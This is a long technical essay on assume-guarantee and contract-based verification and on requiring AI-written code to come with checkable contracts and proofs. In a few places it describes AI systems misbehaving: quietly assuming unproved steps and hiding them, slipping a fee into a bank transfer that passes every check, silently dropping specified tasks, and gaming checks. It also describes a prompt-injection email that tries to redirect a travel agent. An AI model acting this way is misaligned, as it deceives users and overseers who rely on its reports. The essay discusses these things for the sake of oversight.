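That proves P under assumption A. Whoever reviews the receiver only has to confirm A, which holds because the receiver repeats a fixed cycle of send, output, acknowledge. A would stay the same even if the receiver also decompressed the data, stored it and wrote a log.

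Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu show that this rule is complete as well as sound. If P holds, there is always an assumption A that proves it, since A can be M2 itself. That choice saves no work, so the rule is useful only when A is much smaller than M2.

### When each part relies on the other

The basic rule needs one part whose guarantee depends on nothing, just as the induction over the call graph started from functions that call nothing. Parts that run at the same time often depend on each other, which can make the reasoning circular. *A Logical View of Composition* gives the simplest form of the circular principle, which is not valid in general: if one part guarantees P1 assuming P2, and the other guarantees P2 assuming P1, then together they guarantee both.

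*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses two small processes to show when circular reasoning is safe. The variables c and d both start at 0. One process repeats the assignment c := d forever, and the other repeats d := c.

Suppose the claim is that the variables c and d are always 0. The process that sets c guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is, and the process that sets d guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is. The claim is true because each process only ever copies a 0.

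Now suppose the claim is that both variables eventually become 1. Each local claim is still true, because if d eventually becomes 1, the process that copies it will set c to 1, and vice versa. But both variables stay at 0 forever, so the conclusion is false, even though the processes and the form of the argument have not changed.

The difference is whether the claim can fail at a particular step. "Always 0" is a safety property, so any violation happens at a definite step. "Eventually 1" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen at some point. No single step can violate it, because the variable could still become 1 later. Abadi and Lamport call violations of liveness properties "sins of omission".

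For safety properties, the circular argument becomes an induction over time if the contract has the form Abadi and Lamport require, where the guarantee holds through step n + 1 whenever the assumption holds through step n. Misra and Chandy also kept the guarantee one step ahead of the assumption, but they counted messages as the steps. The proof goes as follows.

1. Before the run starts, nothing has broken either assumption, so both guarantees hold in the initial state.
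2. Suppose both guarantees have held through step n. Each is the other part's assumption, so both assumptions have held through step n.
3. By the contracts, both guarantees hold through step n + 1. Repeating the argument covers every step of the run.

The head start is essential. If the contract required only that P holds whenever A does, a part could break P first and still satisfy the contract if the other part later broke A. Requiring the stronger form does not make programs harder to write, because a real program could exploit the weaker one only by predicting that its environment was about to break A.

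Liveness needs a different argument. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) proves safety by induction on the number of messages, but proves liveness with techniques like those used to show that a sequential program terminates. As with recursive functions, at least one part has to make progress without waiting for the others. If the process that sets d guaranteed to set it to 1 within ten steps whatever c did, the basic rule would apply and c would eventually become 1 too. So if two services each guarantee a reply once the other has written, a reviewer should ask which one writes first.

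When the circular reasoning is sound, the assumptions can be very short. In another of Abadi and Lamport's examples, two processes compute the greatest common divisor of a and b by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. One process changes only a, and the other changes only b. In a more realistic version, the process that changes a starts by copying b into a private variable, then compares and subtracts in separate steps, so it might subtract an outdated value. It works correctly as long as b doesn't change while a is larger than b. Its reviewer needs to know only that about the other process, and the other reviewer needs only the same condition with a and b swapped.

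Abadi and Lamport proved a general theorem for combining such contracts, but by 1994 they had applied it only to toy examples. They thought most practical applications didn't need the theorem, because people dividing up a system they already know can tailor each part's assumptions to the actual parts around it. A contract that covers unknown surroundings is for modules that other people will reuse.

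### Maier's limit on circular rules

The circular rule has many variants, each with a side condition to exclude the unsound cases. Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003), proved that none of them can be sound, complete and compositional at once. A rule is sound if its conclusion is true whenever the rule applies, and complete if it applies whenever its premises and conclusion are both true. It is compositional if each condition it checks is about only one part.

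Maier's proof is abstract, but a vault can illustrate it. The vault opens only if two modules turn their keys in the same minute, and each module's code fixes the one minute when it turns its key. The property to prove is that the vault stays shut. The circular premises hold trivially, because each module keeps the vault shut on the assumption that the vault stays shut. The side condition therefore has to determine whether the two minutes differ.

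Suppose the side condition consists of three yes-or-no questions about each module. The answers can form only eight patterns, so among nine modules with nine different minutes, two must share a pattern, say those for minutes 4 and 7. A complete rule has to accept module 4 together with module 7, since that vault never opens. A sound rule has to reject two copies of module 7. But swapping module 4 for a second module 7 changes none of the answers, so the rule must treat both pairs alike and gets one of them wrong. The same argument applies to any fixed number of questions, because there are always enough different minutes that two modules must share a pattern.

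This does limited damage. The rule must be sound, so in practice a compositional circular rule sometimes fails to approve a system that works, just as the call rule raises false alarms. The remedy is also similar. If one contract adds that its module turns its key only in minute 4, and the other adds the same clause for minute 7, each clause is about one module, and comparing them shows that the keys never turn in the same minute. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed that extra assertions of this kind are enough to make a circular rule complete, and that they need to mention only the interface between the parts.

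Somebody still has to find these assertions. Maier describes a trade-off in which the proof deals with simpler parts but is harder to find. Maier favours the incomplete rules for automatic tools, which run out of memory on whole systems. For proofs by hand, where people can simplify the system in other ways, a complete rule that sometimes requires considering both parts together may be better.

### Learning the assumption from counterexamples

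Cobleigh and colleagues automated the search for the assumption in the basic rule. They used Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an unknown set of permitted action sequences from answers to queries. L* represents each candidate set as an automaton, a diagram of states with the actions permitted in each. A model checker supplies the answers in the following loop.

1. The learner proposes short sequences of the actions at the interface, such as send, output and acknowledge. The model checker plays each one against M1 and records whether P survives.
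2. From these answers the learner builds the smallest automaton that fits them. This is the candidate assumption A.
3. The model checker tests M1 under A. If M1 can still break P, then A permits too much. The learner receives the offending sequence and goes back to step 1.
4. If M1 passes, the model checker tests whether M2 satisfies A. If it does, the basic rule applies and P is proved.
5. If M2 breaks A, the model checker replays the offending sequence against M1. If P fails, the sequence is a real bug and the search ends. If P survives, A was too strict, and the learner uses the sequence to loosen it.

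In the channel example, the learner's first guess had one state, in which the receiver could acknowledge at any time but never produce an output. The model checker rejected it with the run "input, send, acknowledge, input". The second guess had two states and was in effect the assumption about outputs and acknowledgements that the reviewer used above. It passed both checks, which completed the proof.

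Cobleigh and colleagues then tried a receiver that can accept several sends before it produces an output. Its sequence send, send, output violated the second guess. The replay showed that the sequence was harmless, since the sender never sends twice without an acknowledgement. The learner loosened its guess, and two rounds later its assumption passed both checks.

The loop always ends. There is a weakest assumption under which M1 keeps P, and it permits exactly the harmless behaviours of the surroundings. Each guess has more states than the one before, so if the weakest assumption has n states, the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses. However, Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) point out in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* that an earlier learner for probabilistic systems might never stop, because its rule was sound but incomplete.

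Cobleigh and colleagues also tested the method on a design model of software for NASA's experimental K9 Mars Rover. The property concerned the order in which two components may read and clear a shared variable. The method found a violation on its fourth guess, an assumption with only five states. Its largest single check explored 464 states, compared with 3,630 for checking the two components together, but the method took 8.6 seconds and the direct check took 0.5. Using less memory but more time is worthwhile only for systems too large to check whole. Later case studies by Pasareanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) were more favourable. Their version starts with only some of the actions at the interface and adds others when a proof needs them, and it could scale significantly better than checking the whole system.

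### Regrouping the parts and joining their invariants

The Rover result suggests that the choice of parts matters as much as the rule. Whether decomposition saves effort at all is disputed (Lamport's *Composition* is subtitled "A Way to Make Proofs Harder"). *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) therefore makes choosing the parts a separate step. Its program splits a system into small components, then regroups them into larger ones before it checks anything. Because many groupings are possible, it picks a few promising ones and tries them in parallel.

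The running example is two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Each database tells a manager when it is prepared. The manager orders them all to commit if every database is prepared, and to abort otherwise. The property to prove is that no database commits while another aborts. With nine databases, the model checker TLC proved this in nearly ten minutes, after generating more than 10 million states. With ten, it had not finished after an hour and more than 48 million states. Splitting the protocol into four components reduced the ten-database case to at most 261,002 states and 1 minute 32 seconds, and regrouping the components reduced the time further. Over a larger set of protocols, the program was competitive with TLC, so not every system gains as much as two-phase commit.

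Model checking covers only a fixed number of databases at a time. Proving the property for any number requires an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the property. For a whole system, such a statement tends to be long because it has to stay true after every step of every part. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split the system into components, give each one a contract, and find a local invariant that proves each contract. Each local invariant has to stay true only after its own component's steps. Joining the local invariants with "and" automatically gives an inductive invariant of the whole system.

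In a simplified two-phase commit, for example, the databases' contract could assume that the manager never orders both a commit and an abort, and never orders a commit until every database has reported that it's prepared. Under that assumption, the databases can't disagree, because a database that aborts before reporting prevents any commit, and once all have reported, none can abort on its own. The manager's contract is to satisfy the assumption, and the manager's reviewer can confirm this from the manager's own record of which databases have reported.

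Dardik and Kang also applied the method to an industrial protocol that MongoDB, a database company, uses to keep copies of data consistent. No existing automatic technique could find an invariant for it. Their method found one semi-automatically, with people supplying part of the proof. They report that the contracts and local invariants gave insights into how each part works that a single invariant for the whole system did not.

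## The proposal to require contracts from AI systems

Meyer expected programmers to write contracts for their own code. The proposal is that AI systems should write them too, and that whoever commissions a program should accept it only if it comes with five things:

- modules small enough to check one at a time
- a contract for each module, including its frame condition, any termination measure and, if it runs alongside others, its rely and guarantee conditions
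- a top-level specification, which the user writes or at least approves
- evidence, in a form that a machine can check, that each body meets its contract
- a list of everything the evidence takes for granted, such as the behaviour of the processor and of any library that nobody has verified.

The list of assumptions matters more than it may seem, because a verifier accepts an assumption without checking it and can prove anything from a false one such as 0 = 1. An AI system that couldn't finish a proof could assume the missing step. A tool should therefore extract the list from the proofs, because the AI system might leave that step out of a list it compiled itself.

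### How much a person still has to read

Review is already a bottleneck. One engineer quoted in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. How much contracts could help depends on what the machine checks and what a person still has to review.

Without a verifier, a person has to read every body and compare it with its contract. If a verifier checks the bodies against their contracts, a person needs to read only the contracts. If the verifier also proves that the contracts together imply the top-level specification, a person needs to read only that specification and the list of assumptions.

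This example again uses a system whose modules each have a 200-line body, a 20-line contract and four dependencies. It supposes that with a hundred modules, the top-level specification and the assumptions fill 300 lines.

| What a person reads | 100 modules | 1,000 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Every body, with the contracts needed to judge it | 30,000 lines | 300,000 lines |
| Every contract, once | 2,000 | 20,000 |
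| The top-level specification and the assumptions | 300 | 300 to 3,000 |

(The earlier figure of 10,000 lines of contracts included rereading the contracts of each module's dependencies. That becomes unnecessary if the verifier checks the calls.)

The first two rows grow in proportion to the number of modules, but the last depends on what the new modules are for. The top-level specification may hardly change if the extra 900 modules make the same service faster, but it will be about ten times as long if they add nine more services of the same size. The list of assumptions grows with the number of outside components the program uses.

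Even if an AI system wrote the inner contracts and nobody reads them, a bad one can't get a wrong program past the top-level specification. If the contract of `swap` guaranteed too little or required too much of its callers, the check of `reverse` would fail. If it guaranteed more than the body of `swap` delivers, the check of `swap` would fail.

However, this protects the user only against faults that the top-level specification rules out. Suppose a bank's specification requires only that transfers never create or destroy money. An AI system writes a `transfer` function that also moves one euro from the customer to a fee account, and it includes the fee in the function's contract. Every check passes, because the total is unchanged. A user who read only the top-level specification could not discover the fee, although they would probably notice it if they read all the contracts.

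*VibeContract* (Wang, 2026) proposes that people read every contract and that tests replace proofs. An AI system splits a request into tasks and writes a contract for each one. Once the developer approves the contracts, the AI system generates code and tests from them. In Wang's example, a program for a cash machine, the function that creates an account contains three assignments and has eight contract clauses. One precondition, `this.balance >= 0`, looks wrong. Taken literally, it refers to the new account's balance, which is still 0 at that point, not the amount the caller supplies. The generated code did test the right value, but Wang had checked all eight clauses by hand and judged them correct. Reading every contract is useful only if the reader stays alert through many obvious clauses.

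### SYSSPEC and OSFoundry

Two systems from Shanghai Jiao Tong University build software from contracts at a larger scale. In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) present one of them, SYSSPEC, and use it to generate a file system, the part of an operating system that stores and finds files. Developers write a specification for each module in structured English, and language models turn it into C code.

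Liu and colleagues limited each module to 500 lines so that it fits in the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The model writes one module at a time, with access only to the contracts of the other modules that module uses. A local check likewise reduces how much a human reader has to read.

The contracts borrow Jones's rely and guarantee conditions but change their meaning. A rely clause in SYSSPEC lists the functions and data structures that a module needs from other modules, rather than limiting interference as Jones's does. Each item must follow from another module's guarantee. A separate part of the specification covers locks.

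For example, the function that creates a file relies on `locate`, which finds the right directory. The contract of `locate` requires its starting directory to be locked. The file-creation function starts with no locks, so it has to lock the root directory before it calls `locate`, and the generated code does so.

For each module, one model writes a version without locks. Another compares it with the specification and reports specific problems until it finds no more or the attempts run out. The models then repeat the process to add the locks.

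The resulting file system has 45 modules and about 4,300 lines of C. It failed 64 of 754 standard tests, all because of features it doesn't implement. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the specification to find out which mattered. With only preconditions, postconditions and invariants, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly implemented 12 of the 40 modules that don't use locking. Adding the rely and guarantee clauses raised that to all 40. Most of the earlier failures were mismatches between interfaces, which one would expect such clauses to prevent.

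In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 81.8% of the modules correctly when it had a plain description and the full source code of the modules they depend on. With the SYSSPEC specifications, it wrote all of them correctly. The specifications also contained hints about algorithms, so the contracts may not explain all of the improvement.

SYSSPEC handles changes much as Meyer's substitution rule would. A developer edits the specification. The change then spreads through the modules that depend on the edited ones until it reaches a module whose guarantee stays the same, and the modules that use that module need no changes. Liu and colleagues added ten features from Ext4, a widely used Linux file system, this way.

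In *OSFOUNDRY*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to a whole operating system. Their system rebuilt xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, as 259 modules totaling about 13,000 lines of C. The rebuilt version starts up and passes all 70 of xv6's functional tests.

OSFoundry also distinguishes assumptions that another module guarantees from assumptions about the machine itself, such as how the processor behaves when it interrupts a program. It calls the second kind platform relies. No module can guarantee them, so they belong on the list of assumptions that a person has to read.

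OSFoundry succeeded at nine of eleven recent bug fixes in the Linux kernel, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex succeeded at five. Both used GPT-5.5. One of OSFoundry's two failures began in the specification. The task was to ensure that resizing a table would finish even while other code was using it. OSFoundry's plan stated this goal correctly, but its generated specification allowed a locking scheme that did not protect code still reading the old table. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code then relied on this faulty specification.

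Neither system would meet the proposed requirement, because neither proves that the code satisfies the specification. Both rely on tests and on language models that compare the code with the specification, so a cautious reviewer would still have to read the bodies. To judge the 259 modules, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each one with the original, including modules that GPT-5.4 had written.

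Even with a verifier, reading all the contracts might save less than the table suggests. The specification of the operating system is about 8,000 lines long, or 31 lines for an average module of 50 lines of code. Reading it instead of the code would save just under 40% of the lines, compared with 90% in the example above. Both projects also started from an existing design, and OSFoundry derived its specification from xv6's source code, so specifying a new system is probably harder.

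### Reviewing the specification and not the code

Some researchers propose that people stop reading AI-written code altogether. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, argues that the specification is the real program and the code is a by-product that an AI system can regenerate at any time. Monperrus gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent, and it produced a working program. Given the same specification, that program then produced another working version of itself.

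Monperrus concludes that reviewers should audit the specification, which takes under five minutes at this length, and suggests limiting specifications to 1,500 words. Monperrus acknowledges that it is an open question whether the approach works with 10,000 or 100,000 words. The experiment also leaves a gap in the argument, because Monperrus checked both programs against the specification by hand. Without a verifier, somebody has to repeat that check for every new version.

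Often nobody has written a specification. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) recover one from a developer's conversation with a coding agent and the resulting code. In a test on 72 coding sessions at an unnamed company, the specifications were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes. To check whether anything important was missing, they had a second agent rebuild each change from the specification alone, and the results scored 5.06 out of 6 on average.

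In one case, the developer's summary left out several details, including that the program must count failed reads separately from failed deletions. The version rebuilt from that summary scored 0.5, while the one rebuilt from the recovered specification scored 6.

Paltenghi and Chandra suggest that people could review these specifications instead of the code, but they have not yet studied whether reviewers can do this well. A specification recovered from finished code may also include the code's mistakes as intended behavior.

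Zietsman (2026) also objects to using AI systems as reviewers, arguing that a reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself and is likely to miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. In one small experiment, Claude reviewed five functions with planted bugs. One function used linear interpolation to estimate interest rates between two dates, but bond markets use a different formula. Claude missed this bug in all five attempts, while a test based on the market convention caught it. The comparison favours the tests, because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were, but it still shows why the top-level specification should come from outside the AI system. Zietsman proposes writing the specification first, then running automatic checks, and using AI review only for what those checks can't cover.

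Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, reports a much larger change, to 189 files in a program of 717,725 lines, that no person reviewed. An AI agent wrote a 55-page specification and checked it against the existing code in fourteen rounds, making about 85 corrections. The agent then wrote the new code and checked that code against the specification in seventeen more rounds, making 116 corrections. Abenhaïm then used the program in about thirty sessions and observed no bugs.

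This is impressive, but Abenhaïm had only skimmed the specification, so there was hardly any human review at either level. The change also involved events that can happen in different orders, and thirty sessions could easily miss a rare order that causes a failure.

### The banking case study

In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) tried the approach on a simulated online bank. Farchi wrote the specification in ordinary language with some mathematics. ChatGPT pointed out ambiguities, drafted proofs and generated the code, which Farchi did not read line by line.

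The main invariant was that the sum of all balances never changes. This holds because a successful transfer of an amount f subtracts f from one balance and adds f to another, and a rejected transfer changes nothing. Farchi then added scheduled and recurring transfers. The program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the invariant and its proof stayed the same, because a scheduled transfer is an ordinary transfer that happens later. Reading only the top-level specification saves time when the specification stays this stable. Farchi notes that conservation rules suit the method unusually well, and that it may not work as smoothly for properties such as security.

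When ChatGPT translated the specification into formal contracts in the same study, it left out the condition that the source account must belong to the user who is paying. The contract would have allowed a transfer out of somebody else's account. The proof did not reveal the omission, because the total is the same whoever pays, and Farchi found it only by reading the contract.

Another gap appears to remain, because the proof treats the source and the target as different accounts but no precondition requires them to be. If an account transfers to itself, the contract gives it two new balances, one lower by f and one higher by f. This is the aliasing problem again, and a precondition that the accounts differ would fix it.

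Once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI system sometimes dropped tasks or sections without saying so. This is a serious problem if nobody reads the code, because a missing feature may not break any invariant. For example, a banking program that never makes its recurring transfers still conserves the total amount of money. A verifier would detect the omission only if the specification required each transfer to happen when it falls due.

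Farchi had a partial safeguard. ChatGPT proposed a list of situations that a test run had to include, such as a failed transfer and a planned transfer followed from scheduling to execution. A program without planned transfers could not have completed that list. But nobody proved that the code met the specification, which Farchi calls the method's central gap.

### Mathematical proofs and agents' actions

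Mathematicians who use proof checkers can already leave most of a proof unread. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much of this material a person needs to read. The proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, while the theorems and the definitions they use take up 55.6 kilobytes, about a quarter of one per cent as much. The only assumptions listed are three standard axioms.

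A tool called Comparator checks whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated in a separate file. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, it generally avoids loading precompiled files because a sophisticated attacker could exploit them. A tool that checks evidence from AI systems needs similar precautions.

Even this small amount of reading can take a long time. A person has to look for mistakes in the theorem and its definitions because a proof checker can't detect them, as *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out. Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 definitions created for OpenAI's files, many for ideas that Lean's standard library already covers. A reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning.

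One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. Its statement is only 223 lines long, but only a specialist in the field who also reads Lean can judge it. OpenAI's records list an AI agent as the reviewer, and four weeks after publication people were still arguing over whether the result answered Connes's question. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, and they expect the same shortage of qualified readers for software specifications. A top-level specification built from familiar terms would help there too.

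Contracts can also cover an AI agent's actions, such as making a payment or sending a document. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must prove that each action is allowed before taking it. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, permits only hotels rated 7 or higher, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate.

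For each of the agent's tools, the two sides agree on a model of what the tool might do. If C stands for the clauses of the contract, the agent must prove two things about an action:

1. The model allows at least one outcome.
2. C holds in every state that the model allows, both during the action and after it.

The proof has to cover every situation that is consistent with what the agent can see and in which C already holds. C then remains true from one action to the next, like a loop invariant. The first condition rules out models that allow no outcomes, which would satisfy the second condition trivially.

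A program called the Airlock checks each proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. After booking a hotel for 900 euros, the agent can commit up to 1,100 more without asking anyone, as long as it meets the other clauses. If the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists for that action, so the Airlock blocks it without having to recognise the email as an attack.

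The family can therefore review the clauses and the models of the tools once and let the Airlock check the agent's individual actions. They still have to trust those models, the Airlock's software and its proof checker. They also have to trust the hotel ratings, which come from an AI model that both sides choose in advance. The contract treats these ratings as true, so a bad hotel with a rating of 8 would satisfy it.

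## The case against: errors that checks at the interface miss

Sceptics expect many failures like the bad hotel with a high rating, because local checks establish a property of the whole only under certain conditions. A checker must be able to judge the property from a single run of the program. The contracts' assumptions about the outside world must be true. And a person or tool must be able to tell whether each step is right. Any of these conditions can fail while every module passes its checks.

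### Two modules that leak only when connected

In the late 1980s, the computer security researcher Daryl McCullough showed that secrecy can hold for each part of a system but fail for the system as a whole.

Two modules, X and Y, handle confidential messages. Each module also sends out a random number of dummy messages, as likely to be odd as even, to disguise how many confidential messages there are. In the evening, each module counts all the messages it received and sent, and publishes whether the total is odd or even. Only X takes instructions from customers.

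X reveals nothing on its own. A customer's secret instruction raises the total by one, but the random dummies make "odd" and "even" equally likely with or without it. Y reveals nothing on its own either, so a reviewer who checks each module for leaks will rightly pass both. Suppose the bank then connects them, so that each sends its dummies to the other.

| | Total for X | Total for Y | Published |
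|---|---|---|---|
| X sends 3 dummies, Y sends 2, no instruction | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | odd, odd |
| The same, plus one secret instruction to X | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | even, odd |

Each dummy now counts in both totals, so the totals differ only by the number of secret instructions. Anyone who sees one "even" and one "odd" knows that X received at least one instruction. Like a one-time cipher key, the dummies were safe to use only once, and connecting the modules in effect used them twice.

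A contract like the one for `withdraw` can't rule this out, because it describes one run at a time. Suppose a module holds a secret bit, and on one run the secret is 0 and the module prints 0. A safe program that always prints 0 could have produced this run, and so could an unsafe one that prints the secret. To judge secrecy, a checker has to consider the whole set of possible runs and determine whether a different secret could have led to the same public output. Computer scientists call such requirements hyperproperties.

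Meyer's substitution rule fails here for the same reason. If a function's postcondition is that the result is 0 or 1, its body might toss a coin. A new body that returns the secret bit meets the same postcondition, so the rule allows the replacement, and every caller that publishes the result now leaks. (A clause that limits what the function may read would catch this particular case.)

In the 1990s, John McLean pointed out that Abadi and Lamport's theorem about combining contracts does not cover such properties, and he worked out which ways of connecting modules preserve them. Secrecy is generally preserved when one module only feeds another, but it can fail when the second also sends messages back. In the bank example, if Y sent its dummies somewhere else, they would still hide the instruction.

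The reply to this argument is to demand more of each part. McCullough proposed a stricter secrecy condition that still holds when parts that meet it are connected. Universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001, is a similar idea in cryptography. It compares a protocol with an imaginary trusted party that does the same job. The protocol passes if the two can't be distinguished from the outside, whatever else is running. A designer can then reason about the larger system as if the trusted party were real.

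A condition of this kind would require the word that X publishes to reveal nothing, even to someone who sees the dummies. X and Y each fail that test when checked alone, so local checks work again. But the stricter condition also rejects modules that would have been safe where the bank meant to use them. Some cryptographic tasks can't meet Canetti's definition at all without outside help, such as a random string that everyone trusts.

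### Shared time and forbidden calls

Modules also affect each other through resources that no contract mentions. Suppose a scheduler calls two functions every 10 milliseconds on the same processor, and each needs 6 milliseconds. Each meets its deadline when it runs alone, but together they need 12 milliseconds. This is easier to repair than the leak, because each contract can state how much processor time its function uses, and someone can add up the figures. The sum is easy to compute however many modules there are, but memory, network connections and every other shared resource each need their own sum.

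*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026) extends contracts to some of these neglected properties for control software in Scania trucks. An ordinary function contract doesn't specify which other functions a function may call, so code from a subcontractor or a language model could meet its contract and still call something unsafe. The paper adds a contract for the whole module that lists the functions other modules may call, the outside functions this module may call, and the order in which the calls must happen.

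Amilon and colleagues give a small example of a monitor that turns on a warning only after several consistent sensor readings. In a faulty version, the code that should turn the warning off writes to another module's warning instead. The start-up function also never makes the call that creates the monitor's own warning variable, so later code writes to a variable that doesn't exist. The checking tool catches the first error, which is a forbidden call. It can't yet catch the second, because they haven't implemented the check on call order, which they expect to be the hardest of their rules to automate.

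They also tried the method on two real modules, one that monitors steering fluid and one that protects a gearbox. Scania's own code passed both the function contracts and the new checks. In preliminary trials, code from two language models passed too. Each module took about two person-weeks of work, only a day of which went to the new kind of contract.

So contracts can cover more than results, but only one property at a time, because somebody has to think of each property, find a way to write it down and build a checker for it. Amilon and colleagues consider it infeasible to express all such requirements in one specification language. A property that nobody thought of goes unchecked, and an AI system that optimises its code to pass the existing checks might well sacrifice it.

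### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after launch. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the explosion to software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted the horizontal bias, a number that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large to fit.

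The conversion belonged to a routine that served no purpose after lift-off. The guidance unit shut down after the error, as its specification required. Its backup ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated a diagnostic message from the guidance unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had found seven variables that might cause such an error and had protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. One of the three was the horizontal bias, which they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, could not get large enough to matter.

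Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *The Lessons of Ariane*, argued that a contract would probably have prevented the loss of Ariane 5. They thought the conversion function should have had the precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. Run-time checks might then have caught the violation during tests. The checks could also have stayed on during the flight, though Jézéquel and Meyer doubted that the computer had time to spare. Most importantly, in their view, any competent quality team would have checked whether every call met the precondition and discovered at once that this was not true on Ariane 5.

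Ken Garlington, an engineer with experience of safety-critical systems, rebutted this argument in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He pointed out that the proposed precondition was wrong. It applied to a function that converts one integer into another, but the software failed while converting a floating-point number into an integer, before the precondition would have been checked. The precondition also set no lower limit, so a large negative number would have passed and caused the same crash.

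Garlington's more important objection is that the reviewers lacked the information to catch the error. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so even a reviewer with a perfect precondition would have had nothing to compare `Maximum_bias` with. The tests did not use the new trajectory either, so no run-time check would have failed. A test of the complete system with realistic flight data would have exposed the fault, with or without contracts.

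Garlington also warned that run-time checks can hide other faults. The checks slow a program down, so its timing changes if engineers test with them on and fly with them off. Parts that interfere with each other only at full speed might then pass every test.

Others took intermediate positions. Robert Dewar, an advocate of the programming language Ada, remarked that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash. Jézéquel conceded to the critics that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but maintained that engineers must check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1998) agreed with Garlington that the error lay in the requirements, but concluded that engineers should have to document such limits explicitly. Ladkin added that safety inspectors might skim over the warning.

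The Inquiry Board's findings partly support the case for contracts. The Board noted that the specification did not state the operating limits that followed from how the unit was built, and that stating them would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory. A verifier would have made the limit harder to miss, because it could not have accepted the conversion without a bound on the horizontal bias. No code inside the guidance unit could have proved that bound, which depends on how the rocket flies, so it would have gone on the list of assumptions that a person has to read. A reader who knew Ariane 5's trajectory could have rejected the bound in minutes, but one who knew only Ariane 4 would probably have approved it, as the original engineers did.

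### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, unlike Ariane's software, had machine-checked proofs. Each of these systems coordinates several servers so that clients see consistent data. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported 16 bugs across the three, found through code review and testing.

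| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server crashed if it received only part of a client's request at first |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not ensure that a duplicated request would take effect only once |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

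A bug in Chapar illustrates the largest group. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers communicated through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Suppose one client stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key. If the network then delivers the "NA" message again, the server applies it and overwrites "Request". A third client can now see the reply but not the request that prompted it, which Chapar should never allow.

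A more alarming bug in Verdi let a client hide a second command inside the text of a key, and the server would execute it. Ordinary requests then returned the wrong values.

These results support the sceptics, since a machine had checked the proofs and the systems still crashed or gave wrong answers. But the location of the bugs also supports contracts. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the protocols. They found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. The bugs were in connecting code, specifications and tools that typically came to only a few hundred lines, which makes these a good place for a reviewer with limited time to start.

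Testing also works better when it can focus on so little code. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test only the unproved parts, mostly where they meet the proved ones, and these tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is partly because they designed the tools after finding the bugs, so the tools might detect a smaller share of the bugs in the next system. They also caution that three research prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample.

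The study suggests that, for AI-written code, the proposed list of assumptions needs an expert reader and its own tests. "The network never duplicates a message" looks harmless in a list of forty assumptions. A verifier won't detect that it's false, but someone who knows UDP will.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

AI systems also produce research reports, designs and forecasts, which no verifier can check. A reviewer could still ask for such work in parts. In a safety analysis, for example, each chapter could list the results it takes from earlier chapters and the conclusion it draws from them. But a person has to judge each step, and a false step may look as convincing as a true one.

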